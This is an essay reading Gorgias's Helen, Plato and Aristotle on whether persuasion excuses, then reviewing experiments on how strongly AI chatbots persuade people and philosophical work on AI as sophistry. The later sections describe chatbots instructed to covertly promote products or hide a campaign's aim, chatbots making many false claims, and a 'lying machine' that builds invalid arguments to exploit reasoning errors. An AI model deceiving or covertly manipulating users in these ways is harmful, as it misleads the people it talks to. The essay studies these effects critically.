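Socrates raises another objection to the argument (460a–461a). He asks whether a pupil must know what is just, and Gorgias says that a pupil who does not know will learn it from him. Socrates then argues that someone who has learned carpentry is a carpenter, so someone who has learned justice is just, and that a just man never wants to do wrong. This implies that no pupil of Gorgias could misuse rhetoric, which contradicts Gorgias's earlier account of who is to blame when one does.

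This catches Gorgias in a contradiction, but the comparison with carpentry is weak, since a thief may know that stealing is unjust. Polus, a younger teacher of rhetoric, complains that Gorgias promised to teach justice only because he was ashamed to refuse. The real Gorgias might have refused, since a character in Plato's *Meno* admires him for never promising to teach virtue and for laughing at those who do. Without that promise, he could make the boxing argument without contradicting himself.

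Aristotle gives a similar argument in his *Rhetoric* (translated by W. Rhys Roberts). He answers the objection that an unjust speaker could do great harm by saying that it applies to every good thing except virtue, and especially to the most useful ones, such as strength, health, wealth and generalship (1355b). He adds that people should be able to argue both sides of a question to see the facts and answer an opponent who argues unfairly. He also finds it absurd to think that a man should be ashamed of being unable to defend himself with his body but not of being unable to defend himself with speech.

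Aristotle can say this more easily than Gorgias because he claims less for rhetoric. He says its task is to find the means of persuasion that each case allows, not simply to succeed. In the same way, a doctor can give excellent treatment to a patient who will never recover. If speakers can do everything right and still fail, rhetoric is not the art of compelling people.

### A proportion in reply to a proportion

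When Polus asks Socrates what he thinks rhetoric is, Socrates calls it a kind of flattery (463a–465e). He lists four arts that care for the body or the soul, and says that each has an imitation that passes for it.

| What it looks after | Real art | Flattery that imitates it |
|---|---|---|
| The body | Gymnastic | Cosmetics |
| The body | Medicine | Cookery |
| The soul | Legislation | Sophistry |
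| The soul | Justice | Rhetoric |

Each flattery aims at pleasure without caring what is best. It also works by habit and guesswork, and cannot explain the causes of what it does. Socrates puts the part about rhetoric in the manner of a geometer:

$$\text{cookery} : \text{medicine} = \text{rhetoric} : \text{justice}$$

In the *Helen*, Gorgias had used a proportion in which speech corresponds to drugs (§14). Whether or not Plato had that sentence in mind, his Socrates pairs medicine with justice and rhetoric with pastry-making. This changes the hearer's position, because a drug works even on a man who does not want its effects, while a cook succeeds by giving the diner what he already likes. On Socrates's account, people follow orators because they enjoy it, which is close to Cleon's complaint about the Assembly.

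Unlike Cleon, Socrates says little about whether the audience is to blame for its taste. He says that if a doctor and a cook competed before children, or men as foolish as children, over who understood food, the doctor would starve (464d–e). Later he predicts that his own trial will be like that of a doctor prosecuted by a cook before a jury of children (521e–522a). The cook would remind the jury of the doctor's knives and bitter drinks, and of his own sweets. We don't usually blame children for preferring sweets, but the jurors who condemned Socrates were adults. Other jurors heard the same speeches and voted to acquit him, so those who convicted him can't plead that nobody could have resisted.

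The comparison with cookery also leaves out much of oratory. Gorgias says that some speeches hurt and frighten people (§14), and a speaker who terrifies the Assembly into war is not giving it pleasure. Cleon insulted his audience and nearly won. Socrates later admits that there could be a noble kind of rhetoric, which would try to improve the citizens whether they liked it or not, but he says that Callicles, Gorgias's host, has never seen it (503a–b). The drug comparison therefore covers more of what speech can do, though cookery better explains why people keep coming back to it.

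### What orators and Helen wanted

Polus objects that orators must be powerful, because like tyrants they can have anyone they wish killed, robbed or banished. Socrates replies that orators and tyrants have the least power of anyone in the city (466b–468e).

1. People often do one thing for the sake of another. A patient drinks a nasty drug for his health, and a merchant goes to sea for money.
2. In such cases what they want is the end, not the thing they do to get it.
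3. The end that everyone wants is something good for themselves.
4. An orator who has a man executed thinks that this will be good for him. If it is actually bad for him, he has done what seemed best to him but not what he wanted.
5. Polus agrees that power is something good for the person who has it. An orator who does not get what he wants therefore has no great power.

Wilburn connects this argument with Gorgias's habit of pairing power and wish, as in the two halves of Palamedes's defence. On Wilburn's reading, Plato accepts that oratory can manipulate an ignorant crowd but holds that this is worthless unless it gets the orator what he really wants.

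Polus can fairly answer that "want" has two senses. A man who unknowingly drinks poisoned wine wants to drink what is in the cup, although he does not want to drink poison. Socrates is right that this man did not get what he was after, but he still did what he chose to do, as Polus would say. Socrates's argument shows that an orator's power may be worthless to the orator, but he can still use it to kill people.

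Nobody in the dialogue applies this to Helen, but if sailing to Troy was bad for her, she did what seemed best to her and not what she wanted. Socrates could then agree with Gorgias that she went unwillingly, without comparing speech to force. It would make no difference whether Paris had misled her or she had made the mistake by herself. Later Socrates says that nobody does wrong because he wants to, and that all wrongdoers act unwillingly (509e). This covers Paris as well as Helen, so it is more generous than the compulsion claim.

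In Plato's *Gorgias*, Socrates says that a wrongdoer should hurry to the judge as he would to a doctor, and accept punishment as a cure before the disease of injustice becomes chronic (480a–b). Gorgias acquits Helen, but if Socrates thought she had done wrong, he would say that she should be punished for her own good.

Plato comes closer to the *Helen* in the *Republic* (412e–413d), where Socrates says that people lose true beliefs unwillingly, through theft, force or sorcery. It is theft when they forget a belief or are argued out of it, force when pain changes their minds, and sorcery when pleasure or fear does. So Plato distinguishes argument from force but agrees that someone talked out of a true belief loses it unwillingly. Socrates then proposes to test future rulers from childhood with fears and pleasures and to choose those who keep their beliefs, so he evidently expects some to pass.

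### A doctor for the soul

In Plato's *Phaedrus*, probably written after the *Gorgias*, Socrates asks what rhetoric would have to be like to count as an art. He describes it as leading the soul with words, in private company as well as in courts and assemblies (261a). Phaedrus has heard only of the public kind. In the *Gorgias*, Socrates talks mostly about speeches to crowds, but this wider definition also covers what Paris said to Helen in private.

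Phaedrus has also heard that an orator needs to know only what will seem just to his audience, not what is just. Socrates answers that even a liar needs to know the truth (261e–262c). The safest way to deceive people is to lead them from one thing to its opposite in small steps, through things that resemble each other. A speaker who does not know how things really differ cannot choose those steps, and may well deceive himself too.

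Socrates's argument shows that knowledge is useful to a speaker but not that it makes him honest. A forger has to know what a real signature looks like, and if Socrates is right, the most dangerous speaker is one who knows the truth and hides it.

Socrates adds that the power of speech depends on the subject (263a–b). When someone says "iron" or "silver", we all think of the same thing, but we disagree with each other, and even with ourselves, about "justice" and "goodness", so we are easier to mislead about these. Paris could hardly have persuaded Helen that Troy was in Sparta, but he might have persuaded her that her marriage was not worth keeping. This counts against Gorgias's claim that persuasion can shape the soul in any way, but it gives Helen some excuse, since her decision was about the kind of subject on which people are most easily misled.

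Socrates then compares rhetoric with medicine (*Phaedrus* 270b). A doctor has to understand the nature of the body, and a speaker the nature of the soul, if they are to work by more than routine. The doctor produces health and strength with drugs and diet, and the speaker produces the belief and virtue he intends. To do this, the speaker must know the types of soul and the types of speech, and which speeches persuade which people and why (271d). He must also recognise these types when he meets them in real life, and know when to speak and when to keep quiet (272a).

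Plato thus adds to Gorgias's drug comparison a doctor who fits the treatment to the patient. If a speech that persuades one sort of person leaves another sort unmoved, no speech compels everyone. But a speaker who had correctly classified Helen might be harder for her to resist than any speaker in Gorgias's works, because he would have chosen his words for her. He would still have persuaded her by appealing to what she cared about, and it is not obvious that this excuses her.

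Even this reformed rhetoric may leave the hearer with belief rather than knowledge, just as most patients take a good doctor's drugs without understanding them. It differs from flattery because the speaker knows what he is doing and aims at virtue, but an ignorant hearer can't easily check either. Plato describes a better arrangement in the *Laws* (720a–e). A free doctor treating free patients asks about the illness, teaches the patient what he can, and prescribes nothing until he has persuaded him, so he might not need an orator like Gorgias to persuade patients for him. Other doctors, mostly slaves treating other slaves, give orders like tyrants and explain nothing.

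### Aristotle on what counts as force

Aristotle's account of voluntary action would excuse a kidnapped Helen, such as one whom Paris had tied up and put on a ship. In the third book of the *Nicomachean Ethics* (translated by W. D. Ross), Aristotle says that we praise and blame people for what they do voluntarily, and pardon or pity them for what they do involuntarily. One kind of involuntary act is a forced one, where the origin of the act is outside the person and he contributes nothing to it, as when he is carried off by a wind or by men who have him in their power (1110a).

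Threats are harder to classify. If a tyrant holds a man's children and will kill them unless the man does something shameful, the man moves his own limbs and could refuse. Aristotle calls such acts mixed, but thinks they are more like voluntary ones, because the man chooses them at the time. We may still pardon him if the pressure was more than human nature can bear. Gorgias never considers whether Helen went because Paris had threatened her daughter, which would have been a better defence than persuasion alone.

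Aristotle then turns to people who say that pleasant and noble things force us because they are outside us (1110b). He does not name Gorgias, but his argument applies to the *Helen*. If such things forced us, he argues, every act would be forced, since everybody does everything for something pleasant or noble. He adds that people who act under force find it painful, while those who act for pleasure enjoy it. He also calls it absurd to blame the pleasant thing and not oneself for being so easily caught, or to take credit for one's fine actions while blaming pleasure for the shameful ones.

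By this standard, speech did not force Helen. Paris's words came from outside her, as all advice does, but she contributed a good deal by listening to him, believing him, approving of the plan and walking to the ship. Gorgias himself says in §12 that the persuaded soul approves of what is done, whereas a person carried off by physical force need not approve.

Ignorance is the other thing that makes an act involuntary, and it gives Helen a better defence. Aristotle allows it as an excuse when someone is mistaken about the particular circumstances, as when he gives another man a drink meant to save his life and it kills him. He does not allow it when someone is mistaken about what he ought to do, because every wicked person is ignorant of that. He also requires that the person regret the act afterwards. If Paris hid the fact that he already had a wife, Helen could plead ignorance, and in the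 *Iliad* she regrets what she did. But if he only convinced her that a wife may leave her husband for another man, Aristotle would blame her.

In the *Rhetoric*, Aristotle sounds more like Gorgias. He says that speakers should not move a judge to anger, envy or pity, because "one might as well warp a carpenter's rule before using it" (1354a). The comparison implies that a judge, like a ruler, cannot help being bent. But he says that jurors give in because they are deciding other people's affairs and listening for their own satisfaction, so they "surrender themselves to the disputants instead of judging between them" (1354b). In political debates, he thinks, people guard against irrelevant talk because their own interests are at stake.

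If Aristotle is right that people judge more carefully when their own interests are at stake, then how well they resist a speech depends partly on how much they care about the outcome. Helen had every reason to be careful, since her life was at stake. But Aristotle was too optimistic about assemblies. The Athenians who voted to invade Sicily were risking their own lives and still believed what they wanted to hear.

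Aristotle also says that truth and justice naturally tend to prevail, so when judges decide wrongly, the speakers who lost are to blame (Rhetoric 1355a). This seems unfair to a speaker like Palamedes, who in myth was convicted of treason though he was innocent.

### What a defender of Gorgias could answer

Gorgias cannot easily answer Aristotle by accepting that every act is forced, because he wants to go on praising and blaming people. A defender of Gorgias who already believes that nobody is responsible for anything could accept it, and Aristotle would not persuade them otherwise, since he only calls the idea absurd.

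A defender of Helen would do better to ask where her contribution came from. She approved of the plan, but only because Paris's words had made it look good to her. Aristotle considers a similar argument later in the third book (1114a–b), that everyone pursues what seems good to them and nobody controls how things seem. He replies that people are partly responsible for their characters, which they form through their actions, and so they are partly responsible for how things seem to them. The defender could point out that Helen's parents and the poets also helped shape her character, and that she chose neither. Aristotle says that in that case virtue would be no more voluntary than vice. That would undermine the praise Gorgias wants to give, but it does not prove that Helen was in control.

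Aristotle's claim that forced people act with pain is easier to attack. In the *Odyssey*, Helen's guests drink her drugged wine and feel no grief. If one of them had cheerfully given away his farm that evening, we would not hold him to the gift just because he had enjoyed making it. So pleasure does not show that an act was voluntary. If some speeches work like that wine, by stopping people from thinking about what they are doing, Aristotle's test would wrongly count their victims as willing. Gorgias would still have to show that Paris gave a speech of this kind, not just that his speech persuaded Helen.

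Finally, a defender could use Aristotle's own allowance for pressure that nobody could withstand. Aristotle applies it to threats and pain, but in the seventh book he says that we also tend to pardon someone who fought against an overwhelming pleasure and lost (1150b). Helen might qualify if she had sent Paris away several times before giving in. Aristotle even mentions her when he advises people to guard against pleasure, saying that we should feel about it as the old men of Troy felt about Helen (1109b). In the *Iliad* they look at her from the city wall and admit that nobody could be blamed for fighting over such a woman, but say that she should go home anyway.

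## How strongly AI systems persuade in experiments

Aristotle was willing to pardon someone who gave in to pressure nobody could have withstood. Whether speech can exert such pressure is partly a question of fact, but Gorgias could only point to examples, such as audiences who shudder and weep at poetry. Researchers can now measure persuasion by having thousands of people talk to the same chatbot. They ask people for their opinion before and after the conversation, and compare the change with that of people who chatted about something else.

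The results are easy to exaggerate because "AI is highly persuasive" can mean that chatbots persuade people better than human speakers do, that they persuade most of the people they talk to, or that nobody can resist them. Gorgias's defence of Helen depends on her being unable to resist the speaker. A speaker could be more persuasive than every rival and still fail to persuade most listeners.

### Chatbots against debaters and fundraisers

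*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports the most demanding comparison with human speakers. In three of the experiments, people in Britain rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, exchanged typed messages with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated their agreement again. Nobody told them whether the persuader was human.

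The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the policies, spent about eight paid hours preparing, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The chatbots in the three experiments ran on leading models from several companies, including versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. They moved opinion by about 13 points compared with a chat about a non-political topic.

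| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion (points) | Chatbots' lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The last lead comes from a comparison within the second experiment only. The coaching let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. Their slight improvement could have been due to chance. No human persuader in the first two experiments had an estimated effect above the chatbots' average.

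Much of the chatbots' lead came from speed. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the chatbots produced 294 words almost at once. Chatbots limited to a human pace and length did no better than the coached debaters. Gorgias also noticed the power of quick thinking in philosophers' debates (§13). A debater who spoke instead of typing would lose much less time, so these results may not hold for a spoken conversation like the one Paris had with Helen.

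A fourth experiment measured donations instead of opinions. A chatbot competed with 18 fundraisers from a firm that had collected for Save the Children for seven years. Each participant received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity. The chatbot raised the average gift by about 21p, while the fundraisers raised it by about 7p. So there is good evidence that chatbots persuade better than people, at least in typed conversations between strangers.

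AI's lead over human persuaders is fairly new. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 900 Americans held ten-minute debates against either GPT-4 or another participant, on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. GPT-4 did about as well as the humans when it had no information about its opponent. When it had a few personal details, such as age, education and political affiliation, the odds that participants would agree more with their opponent afterwards were 81% higher than in debates between two people.

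This is weak support for Plato's suggestion in the *Phaedrus* that a skilled speaker fits his words to the type of soul in front of him. Salvi's team first reported that GPT-4 was significantly more persuasive with personal details than without them, but withdrew this claim in an *Author Correction* (2026) after finding a calculation error. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), a much larger study, tested several ways of tailoring arguments to the individual and found that they added less than half a point on average. Plato would not count someone's age and party as the type of their soul, and none of these experiments tested a speaker who knew the hearer well.

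### True facts and false ones

The *Levers* experiments are the best evidence on what makes a chatbot persuasive. In them, 76,977 British adults discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 AI models, and an average conversation moved opinion by about nine points. Larger models were somewhat more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that training a model with ten times as much computing power would add about 1.6 points. Two versions of GPT-4o differed by 3.5 points, apparently because the developer had given the later one further training.

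The chatbots' instructions also affected how persuasive they were. Chatbots that the researchers told to give facts and evidence shifted opinion by 10.6 points, while those told only to be as persuasive as possible shifted it by 8.3. Some subtler methods, such as presenting the policy in terms of the hearer's moral values, were less persuasive than using no particular method. In general, people moved further towards a chatbot's position when it made a larger number of checkable claims.

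The chatbots seem to have changed people's minds by informing them, which fits the view that persuasion is the opposite of force, but their claims were often false. An AI program with web search rated 81% of the claims as accurate, and professional fact-checkers who reviewed a sample mostly agreed. Accuracy tended to fall as the chatbots became more persuasive. When the later version of GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

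The false claims were probably a by-product of making so many claims. The researchers told one model to make things up, and it persuaded people no better. This was a weak test, since the instruction raised the share of false claims by only 2.5 percentage points. But across all conditions, false claims gave no extra advantage once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims.

False claims seem to persuade about as well as true ones. In the contest with the debaters, Hackenburg and colleagues found that the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims. Participants who had heard a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to think that their partner had made things up. False claims were also linked as closely as true ones to participants' feeling that they had learned a lot.

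People who changed their minds in these conversations were therefore responding to what looked like evidence, but many of them had not learned anything true. Socrates would say that they had beliefs but not knowledge. Much like jurors listening to a speech "written with art but not spoken with truth", they depended on the speaker to inform them. This is a reason to worry about who controls chatbots, but it does not show that the chatbots forced anyone, since a person can weigh the evidence well and still believe a false witness.

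The experiments leave open why the number of claims affects persuasion. Each claim may add a little weight to the case, or a long list may be more likely to include the one argument that a particular hearer cares about. In either case, the hearer is responding to reasons. But she may also take the number of claims as a sign that the case is strong, without following any of it. The unrestricted chatbots made about 37 checkable claims in a typical conversation, more than two a minute, and at that rate few people can have checked many of them. A hearer in that position is closer to being overwhelmed, though she could still ask the chatbot to slow down, or check the claims herself later.

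### Changing a mind and getting a signature

Futter, in his reading of the *Helen*, distinguishes persuading someone that something is true from persuading them to do something. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) provides some experimental support for this distinction. The researchers had chatbots ask British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, people had to enter their name and email address on a separate website.

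Compared with a neutral chat, talking to a persuasive chatbot raised the share of people who signed a petition by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. The versions that most increased support for a petition were not the ones that collected the most signatures. Focusing on facts about the issue was among the best ways to change people's opinions but the least effective of eight ways to get them to sign, although it still increased signatures. Opinions also changed mainly among people who had not supported the petition, whereas the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did.

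The comparisons covered only 15 versions of the conversation in one experiment and eight in the other, so they could easily have missed a moderate correlation. Still, the results count against Gorgias's assumption that people who believe a speaker will readily do what he wants. Many of the people who signed seem to have needed a push to act on a view they already held. If Helen was like them, she was already half inclined to leave Sparta, and Paris's words explain less of what she did than Gorgias supposes.

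### How many people gave in

An average shift of 13 points could mean that everyone moved a little or that a few people moved a long way, so the share of people who changed their minds is a more useful figure. In the contest with the debaters, 48% of the people who opposed a policy at the start supported it after talking to a chatbot, compared with between 24% and 34% after talking to the various groups of humans. This is remarkable for a 15-minute conversation. But slightly more than half of the opponents who talked to a chatbot still did not support the policy, even though the debaters had picked these policies because they expected to argue them persuasively.

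A shopping experiment comes closer to showing that chatbots persuade most people. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) secretly marked a fifth of an e-book catalogue for promotion, then let about 2,000 people who read e-books each choose a book to receive. A promoted book was chosen by 22.4% of people using an ordinary search page that placed those books near the top, compared with 61.2% of people using a chatbot instructed to push them. Few of the chatbot's users noticed that it was promoting anything.

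Most people took a book that the chatbot promoted, but about a fifth would have done so anyway, so the chatbot changed the choice of roughly four people in ten. They had little at stake, since only about a third of all participants preferred to keep their book when the researchers offered them a dollar for it. In the petition experiments, the persuasive conversations changed the decisions of at most about one person in five. Chatbots can win over a majority when people have no strong preference, but there is little evidence that they do so on questions people care about.

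### Whether the persuaded could have resisted

If half of the opponents kept their opinion, Gorgias is wrong to claim in §13 that persuasion can shape every soul in any way. But the other half may still have been unable to resist, just as a man who slips on ice is no less helpless because other people stayed upright. Knowing what the persuaded people would have done in slightly different circumstances would help us find out whether they could have resisted.

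Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, come close to testing this. They had 1,500 British adults discuss a policy with a chatbot that was working for a campaign and had been instructed to hide its aim. Some participants saw no notice, some saw a label about AI-generated content, and others saw the label and the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide its aim. The chatbot behaved the same way with everyone.

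Opinion shifted by 12.6 points among people given no notice. The label identifying the AI made no real difference, probably because nearly everyone realised they were talking to a machine anyway. People who had seen the instructions shifted by only 6.3 points and reported arguing back more in their own minds.

Drugs, by contrast, usually work whatever the patient knows about them. Because participants were assigned at random to see the instructions or not, the groups should have been equally easy to persuade, so some people in the other groups would probably have moved less if they had known what the chatbot was trying to do. They seem to have been off their guard rather than compelled by speech. Pride may explain some of the difference, if people who had seen the warning did not want to admit that the chatbot had convinced them. The remaining 6.3 points were not necessarily impossible to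 resist, because a person who knows that a speaker is partisan may still think some of his arguments are good.

Warnings do not always help. In the shopping experiment, Salvi and colleagues told one group that the chatbot would promote certain books and marked those as sponsored. Even so, 55.5% of the group chose a sponsored book, not significantly fewer than without the warning. Shoppers who want a recommendation and have little to lose may not mind that someone has paid for it, whereas people generally dislike finding out that a political campaign has tried to manipulate them. This explanation is only a guess, because the two warnings also differed in wording and detail.

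Time weakens the effect more reliably. In the *Levers* experiments, about 40% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues went back to people who had talked to a chatbot or a human persuader five to ten months earlier. Among those who answered, the chatbots' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had become too small to detect. In the fundraising experiment, people who had talked to the chatbot were no longer measurably more generous after four and a half months.

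The Athenians therefore had reason to vote twice on important questions, although the night between votes is much shorter than a month and nobody measured what happened overnight. Participants had only one or a few short conversations, whereas Paris could talk to Helen every day, and people can return to a chatbot just as often. None of these experiments shows whether the effect would build up or wear off with daily conversation.

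### Paid listeners and small stakes

The researchers paid their participants, which probably made the chatbots look more persuasive than they would be elsewhere. Paid participants have a reason to read several long messages about a policy, while most people who receive such messages from a campaign can ignore them. Gorgias's argument has the same weakness, because he assumes Helen is already listening and never asks why.

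Most of the results also depend on people's reports of their own opinions. A participant can move a slider from 40 to 55 out of politeness, or because the question is fresh in her mind. Some of the change lasted for months, which suggests that it was not all politeness, and the petitions and donations show that chatbots can affect what people do. But these actions were easy, and nobody had to give up anything they valued greatly. A person who donates 20p after a friendly conversation might be much harder to persuade to leave her marriage.

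The averages may also hide a few people who are extremely easy to persuade. Hackenburg and colleagues compared 49 groups, divided by characteristics such as age, politics and knowledge of the issue, and chatbots were clearly more persuasive than humans in 45 of them. The chatbots' advantage was therefore widespread, but these comparisons would not reveal a small number of people, spread across the groups, who could hardly resist. Someone who is grieving, ill or very lonely may respond differently from the average participant. To learn whether speech could compel such a person, researchers would have to follow her through many conversations and see whether she ever said no.

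## Persuasive AI read as sophistry, and who is to blame

Experiments can measure how much a chatbot persuades people, but they cannot settle whether someone who acts on what it says is to blame. Several philosophers have compared AI systems with the sophists or with older Greek ideas of persuasion. Most of them mean sophistry in general, arguing cleverly without caring about the truth, and they do not base their arguments on the *Helen*.

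### Arguments that exploit mistakes

Clark and Bringsjord (2024) make the most direct comparison in *Illusory Arguments by Artificial Agents*. They define a sophist as someone who offers an argument to make an audience believe its conclusion, while knowing that the argument is, or may well be, invalid or based on false premises. The sophist must also have beliefs about what the audience thinks now and what it will think after hearing the argument. Clark and Bringsjord refer to Plato's *Protagoras* and *Gorgias*, but not to the *Helen*.

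Their example of an artificial sophist is the "lying machine", a program Clark described in 2010. It stores information about the world separately from information about its audience's beliefs. It then uses a psychological theory of reasoning to predict which bad inferences people will accept, and builds an argument from premises they already hold.

One such argument is about whether a woman called Cindy needs to wear a mask. The reader first agrees that at least one of two statements is true: if Cindy has recovered from COVID-19, she is little threat to others, and if she has been vaccinated, she is little threat to others. Cindy has either recovered or been vaccinated, so she is little threat and needs no mask. The conclusion doesn't follow, because perhaps only the statement about the vaccine is true, and Cindy has recovered but was never vaccinated. The argument sounds right to readers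 who slip from "at least one is true" to "both are true".

Clark tested the machine's arguments on people in two experiments. In the first, some people solved short reasoning problems alone, while others judged the machine's argument for one of the answers. Intuition leads to the right answer on half the problems and a wrong answer on the rest. People working alone scored 22 percentage points lower on the misleading problems, and people who read the machine's arguments scored 68 points lower. In the second experiment, people saw a valid argument for the right answer beside the machine's argument for the wrong one. They tended to prefer the machine's argument, and they remained confident throughout.

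This is better evidence for the compulsion claim than a weeping theatre audience, because the readers made the mistake even with the correct argument on the same page. Unlike people who have measured the lines in Futter's optical illusion, they went on believing the wrong answer. Still, anyone who stops to ask whether both statements about Cindy have to be true can find the error. Clark and Bringsjord want schools to teach formal logic from an early age, and engineers to build machines that flag invalid arguments. Teaching logic would be pointless if nobody could resist a sophism, so they evidently think people can learn to resist one.

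Clark and Bringsjord also consider the objection that real sophists often deceived people with valid reasoning, or did not bother with formal arguments at all. They reply that sophists could use any kind of argument but specialised in arguments that are invalid but convincing. This doesn't describe the *Helen* very well, because Gorgias's reasoning about speech is roughly valid once we add the unstated premise that coercion excuses the person coerced. Its weak point is the premise that speech compels, so on their definition the speech is sophistry only if Gorgias knew that this premise was false or might well be.

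### Who supplies the arguments

McKenna (2025), in *Sophistry on steroids?*, is less worried about bad arguments. Like Clark and Bringsjord, he discusses sophists in general, not the *Helen*. He sets aside lies and misinformation and asks what would be wrong with an AI system that gave people real reasons for conclusions its owners accept. He sees nothing irrational in people changing their minds because a chatbot gave them a good argument.

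McKenna is concerned about where the arguments come from. Someone who argues with you is normally committed to what he says, or at least has to look committed. An AI system will argue for either side on request, much as a sophist would for a paying client. It can also produce huge numbers of arguments within minutes, and only a few companies can afford to build the most advanced systems. McKenna concludes that a few powerful actors could dominate the "marketplace of arguments", the stock of arguments people draw on when discussing public questions. This could happen even if the systems' owners meant well.

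McKenna relies on research in which AI was about as persuasive as people, and he expects human wariness to limit further gains. The contest with elite debaters has since made the first assumption out of date. His main argument still holds, because a company that produced enough arguments of ordinary quality could crowd out its opponents. A more serious objection is that the same chatbot will give the other side's case to anyone who asks, which Paris would probably not have done for Helen. AI could therefore widen the range of arguments people meet, although nobody has to ask for the other side.

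If McKenna is right, a voter could carefully weigh every argument she encountered and still go wrong, because the best arguments against a policy never reached her. No single speech would have overpowered her, and every claim she read might have been true. Her excuse would resemble that of the juror who hears only false witnesses, but it would be weaker if she could easily have looked for the other side. Gorgias cannot account for this kind of excuse in §12, where he considers one speaker and one hearer.

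### Speech with a body and without one

Sarra (2026), in *Legal Persuasion in the Age of AI*, starts before the sophists, in a culture without writing. People there, he argues, could not separate a word from the living body that spoke it. Speech touched the hearer much as a body does, so neither the humble nor the powerful could resist it, and the Greeks worshipped this force as the goddess Peitho. Writing then turned words into objects that people could copy, take apart and study. Sarra sees machine-generated text as the latest stage of this process.

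Sarra does not discuss the *Helen*, but his account of early persuasion comes close to the compulsion claim. Gorgias also gives speech a body, though a tiny and invisible one (§8). The history is difficult to test, and Sarra himself notes that archaeological finds have led critics to question how completely writing disappeared in early Greece. Chatbots change people's minds with typed messages, so persuasion does not require a body, though a body may still help.

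Sarra's distinction between persuasion and persuasiveness is more useful for questions of blame. For Sarra, persuasion is a psychological effect that advertisers and propagandists are content to produce by any means. Persuasiveness is an argument's ability to stand up to rational objections in a particular dispute. Such an argument may still fail to persuade a prejudiced judge, and Sarra says we can then criticise the judge for preferring a view that never faced the same test.

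Sarra's account implies that people can be at fault for *not* being persuaded. This would make no sense if speech acted on the soul as a drug acts on the body, since nobody criticises a patient whose body doesn't respond to a drug. But Sarra's test needs an opponent who knows the good objections, and a court provides one. Someone alone with a chatbot can raise only her own objections, and the chatbot may answer all of them well because she doesn't know the best ones.

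### The drug comparison again

*ASTÉISM 2.0* (Popova and Prokopenko, 2025) also uses the drug comparison, calling asteism a *pharmakon*, or drug. Asteism is a polite irony that mixes praise with reproach, as when a chatbot tells a user that his question is elegantly phrased but rests on a misunderstanding. According to the paper, it can provoke thought and relieve loneliness, but it can also make people dependent on clever flattery and less able to enjoy plain conversation. The paper takes the idea of the *pharmakon* from Plato's *Phaedrus* by way of Derrida. It lists the *Helen* in its references, but its discussion of Gorgias draws on *On Not Being*.

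Popova and Prokopenko offer no measurements of the benefits or the harms, so their account is best taken as a hypothesis. They say that nobody can separate the cure from the poison, yet they recommend careful dosing, with shorter sessions and constant awareness that one is talking to a machine. This advice is in tension with their claim, because people can find the right dose only if they can tell when the chatbot is harming them. A user who can limit his own dose is also much less helpless than the guests whose wine Helen drugged.

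Lvovsky's *The Speaking Kind; or Return of the Pharmakon* also quotes Derrida's remark that living speech adapts to its hearers, and that the same ability makes sophistry dangerous. This remark suits chatbots better than the story about the invention of writing does. In the *Phaedrus*, Socrates complains that a written text gives the same answer however often you question it. A chatbot's answers are written, but they change with the questions, so its readers are exposed to the danger Derrida finds in speech.

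### Looking for a guilty persuader

Gorgias holds that the persuader alone is to blame (§12). None of these writers applies that rule to a machine, and to do so we would first need to know who the persuader is.

Clark and Bringsjord think that the large language models behind today's chatbots are tools of sophistry rather than sophists, because they have no beliefs or intentions. Clark and Bringsjord call the lying machine a real artificial sophist because it explicitly represents beliefs and intentions. *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs* (2025) also suggests that a model can argue well without much understanding. Models often swayed people in debates but could not show that they grasped the deeper structure of the dialogue.

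Clark and Bringsjord's main reason is that a language model processes only numbers, which have no content that could be true or false. A critic could reply that brain cells only pass signals to one another, yet people have beliefs. This dispute matters less for blame than it may seem, because the lying machine has stored beliefs and a goal, and still nobody would put it on trial. It doesn't understand that deceiving people is wrong, and somebody else gave it the goal.

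McKenna treats AI as a technology of persuasion, like radio, and says that the people who use it to change minds are the persuaders. This is convincing when a person has set the aim. A campaign that tells a chatbot to win votes and hide its purpose is in Paris's position, even if it never sees the conversations. The company that built the model is more like the boxing teacher in Plato's *Gorgias*, except that a teacher cannot follow his pupils around. A company that runs the model on its own computers can often watch for misuse and cut a customer off, so we can fairly expect more of it.

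McKenna's answer works less well when nobody set out to persuade anyone. Burtell and Woodside point out in *Artificial Influence* (2023) that AI systems may persuade people even if nobody designed them to. Sarra thinks this creates a dilemma. We normally hold someone responsible for persuading only if they intended to, and a machine has no intentions. If we keep intention in the definition of persuasion, we are tempted to treat the machine as a person, but if we drop it, we can hardly distinguish persuasion from any other influence on behaviour.

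Popova and Prokopenko describe the result as manipulation without a manipulator. They hold developers responsible for what a system can do, the people who train it for the data, platforms for how they present it, and users for how they interpret it. They think nobody is fully responsible for some of the remaining effects, which emerge from the whole arrangement. This may sometimes be true, but their example is doubtful. They say a chatbot's wit follows whatever pattern keeps users engaged. Somebody decided to aim for engagement, and once a company can see that its product holds people's attention by flattering them, it can no longer call the flattery an accident.

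Usually we could accuse such a company of carelessness at most. Gorgias's comparison with kidnapping does not cover carelessness, because kidnapping is deliberate. We would need a different standard, such as whether the company could have foreseen the harm and prevented it at a reasonable cost.
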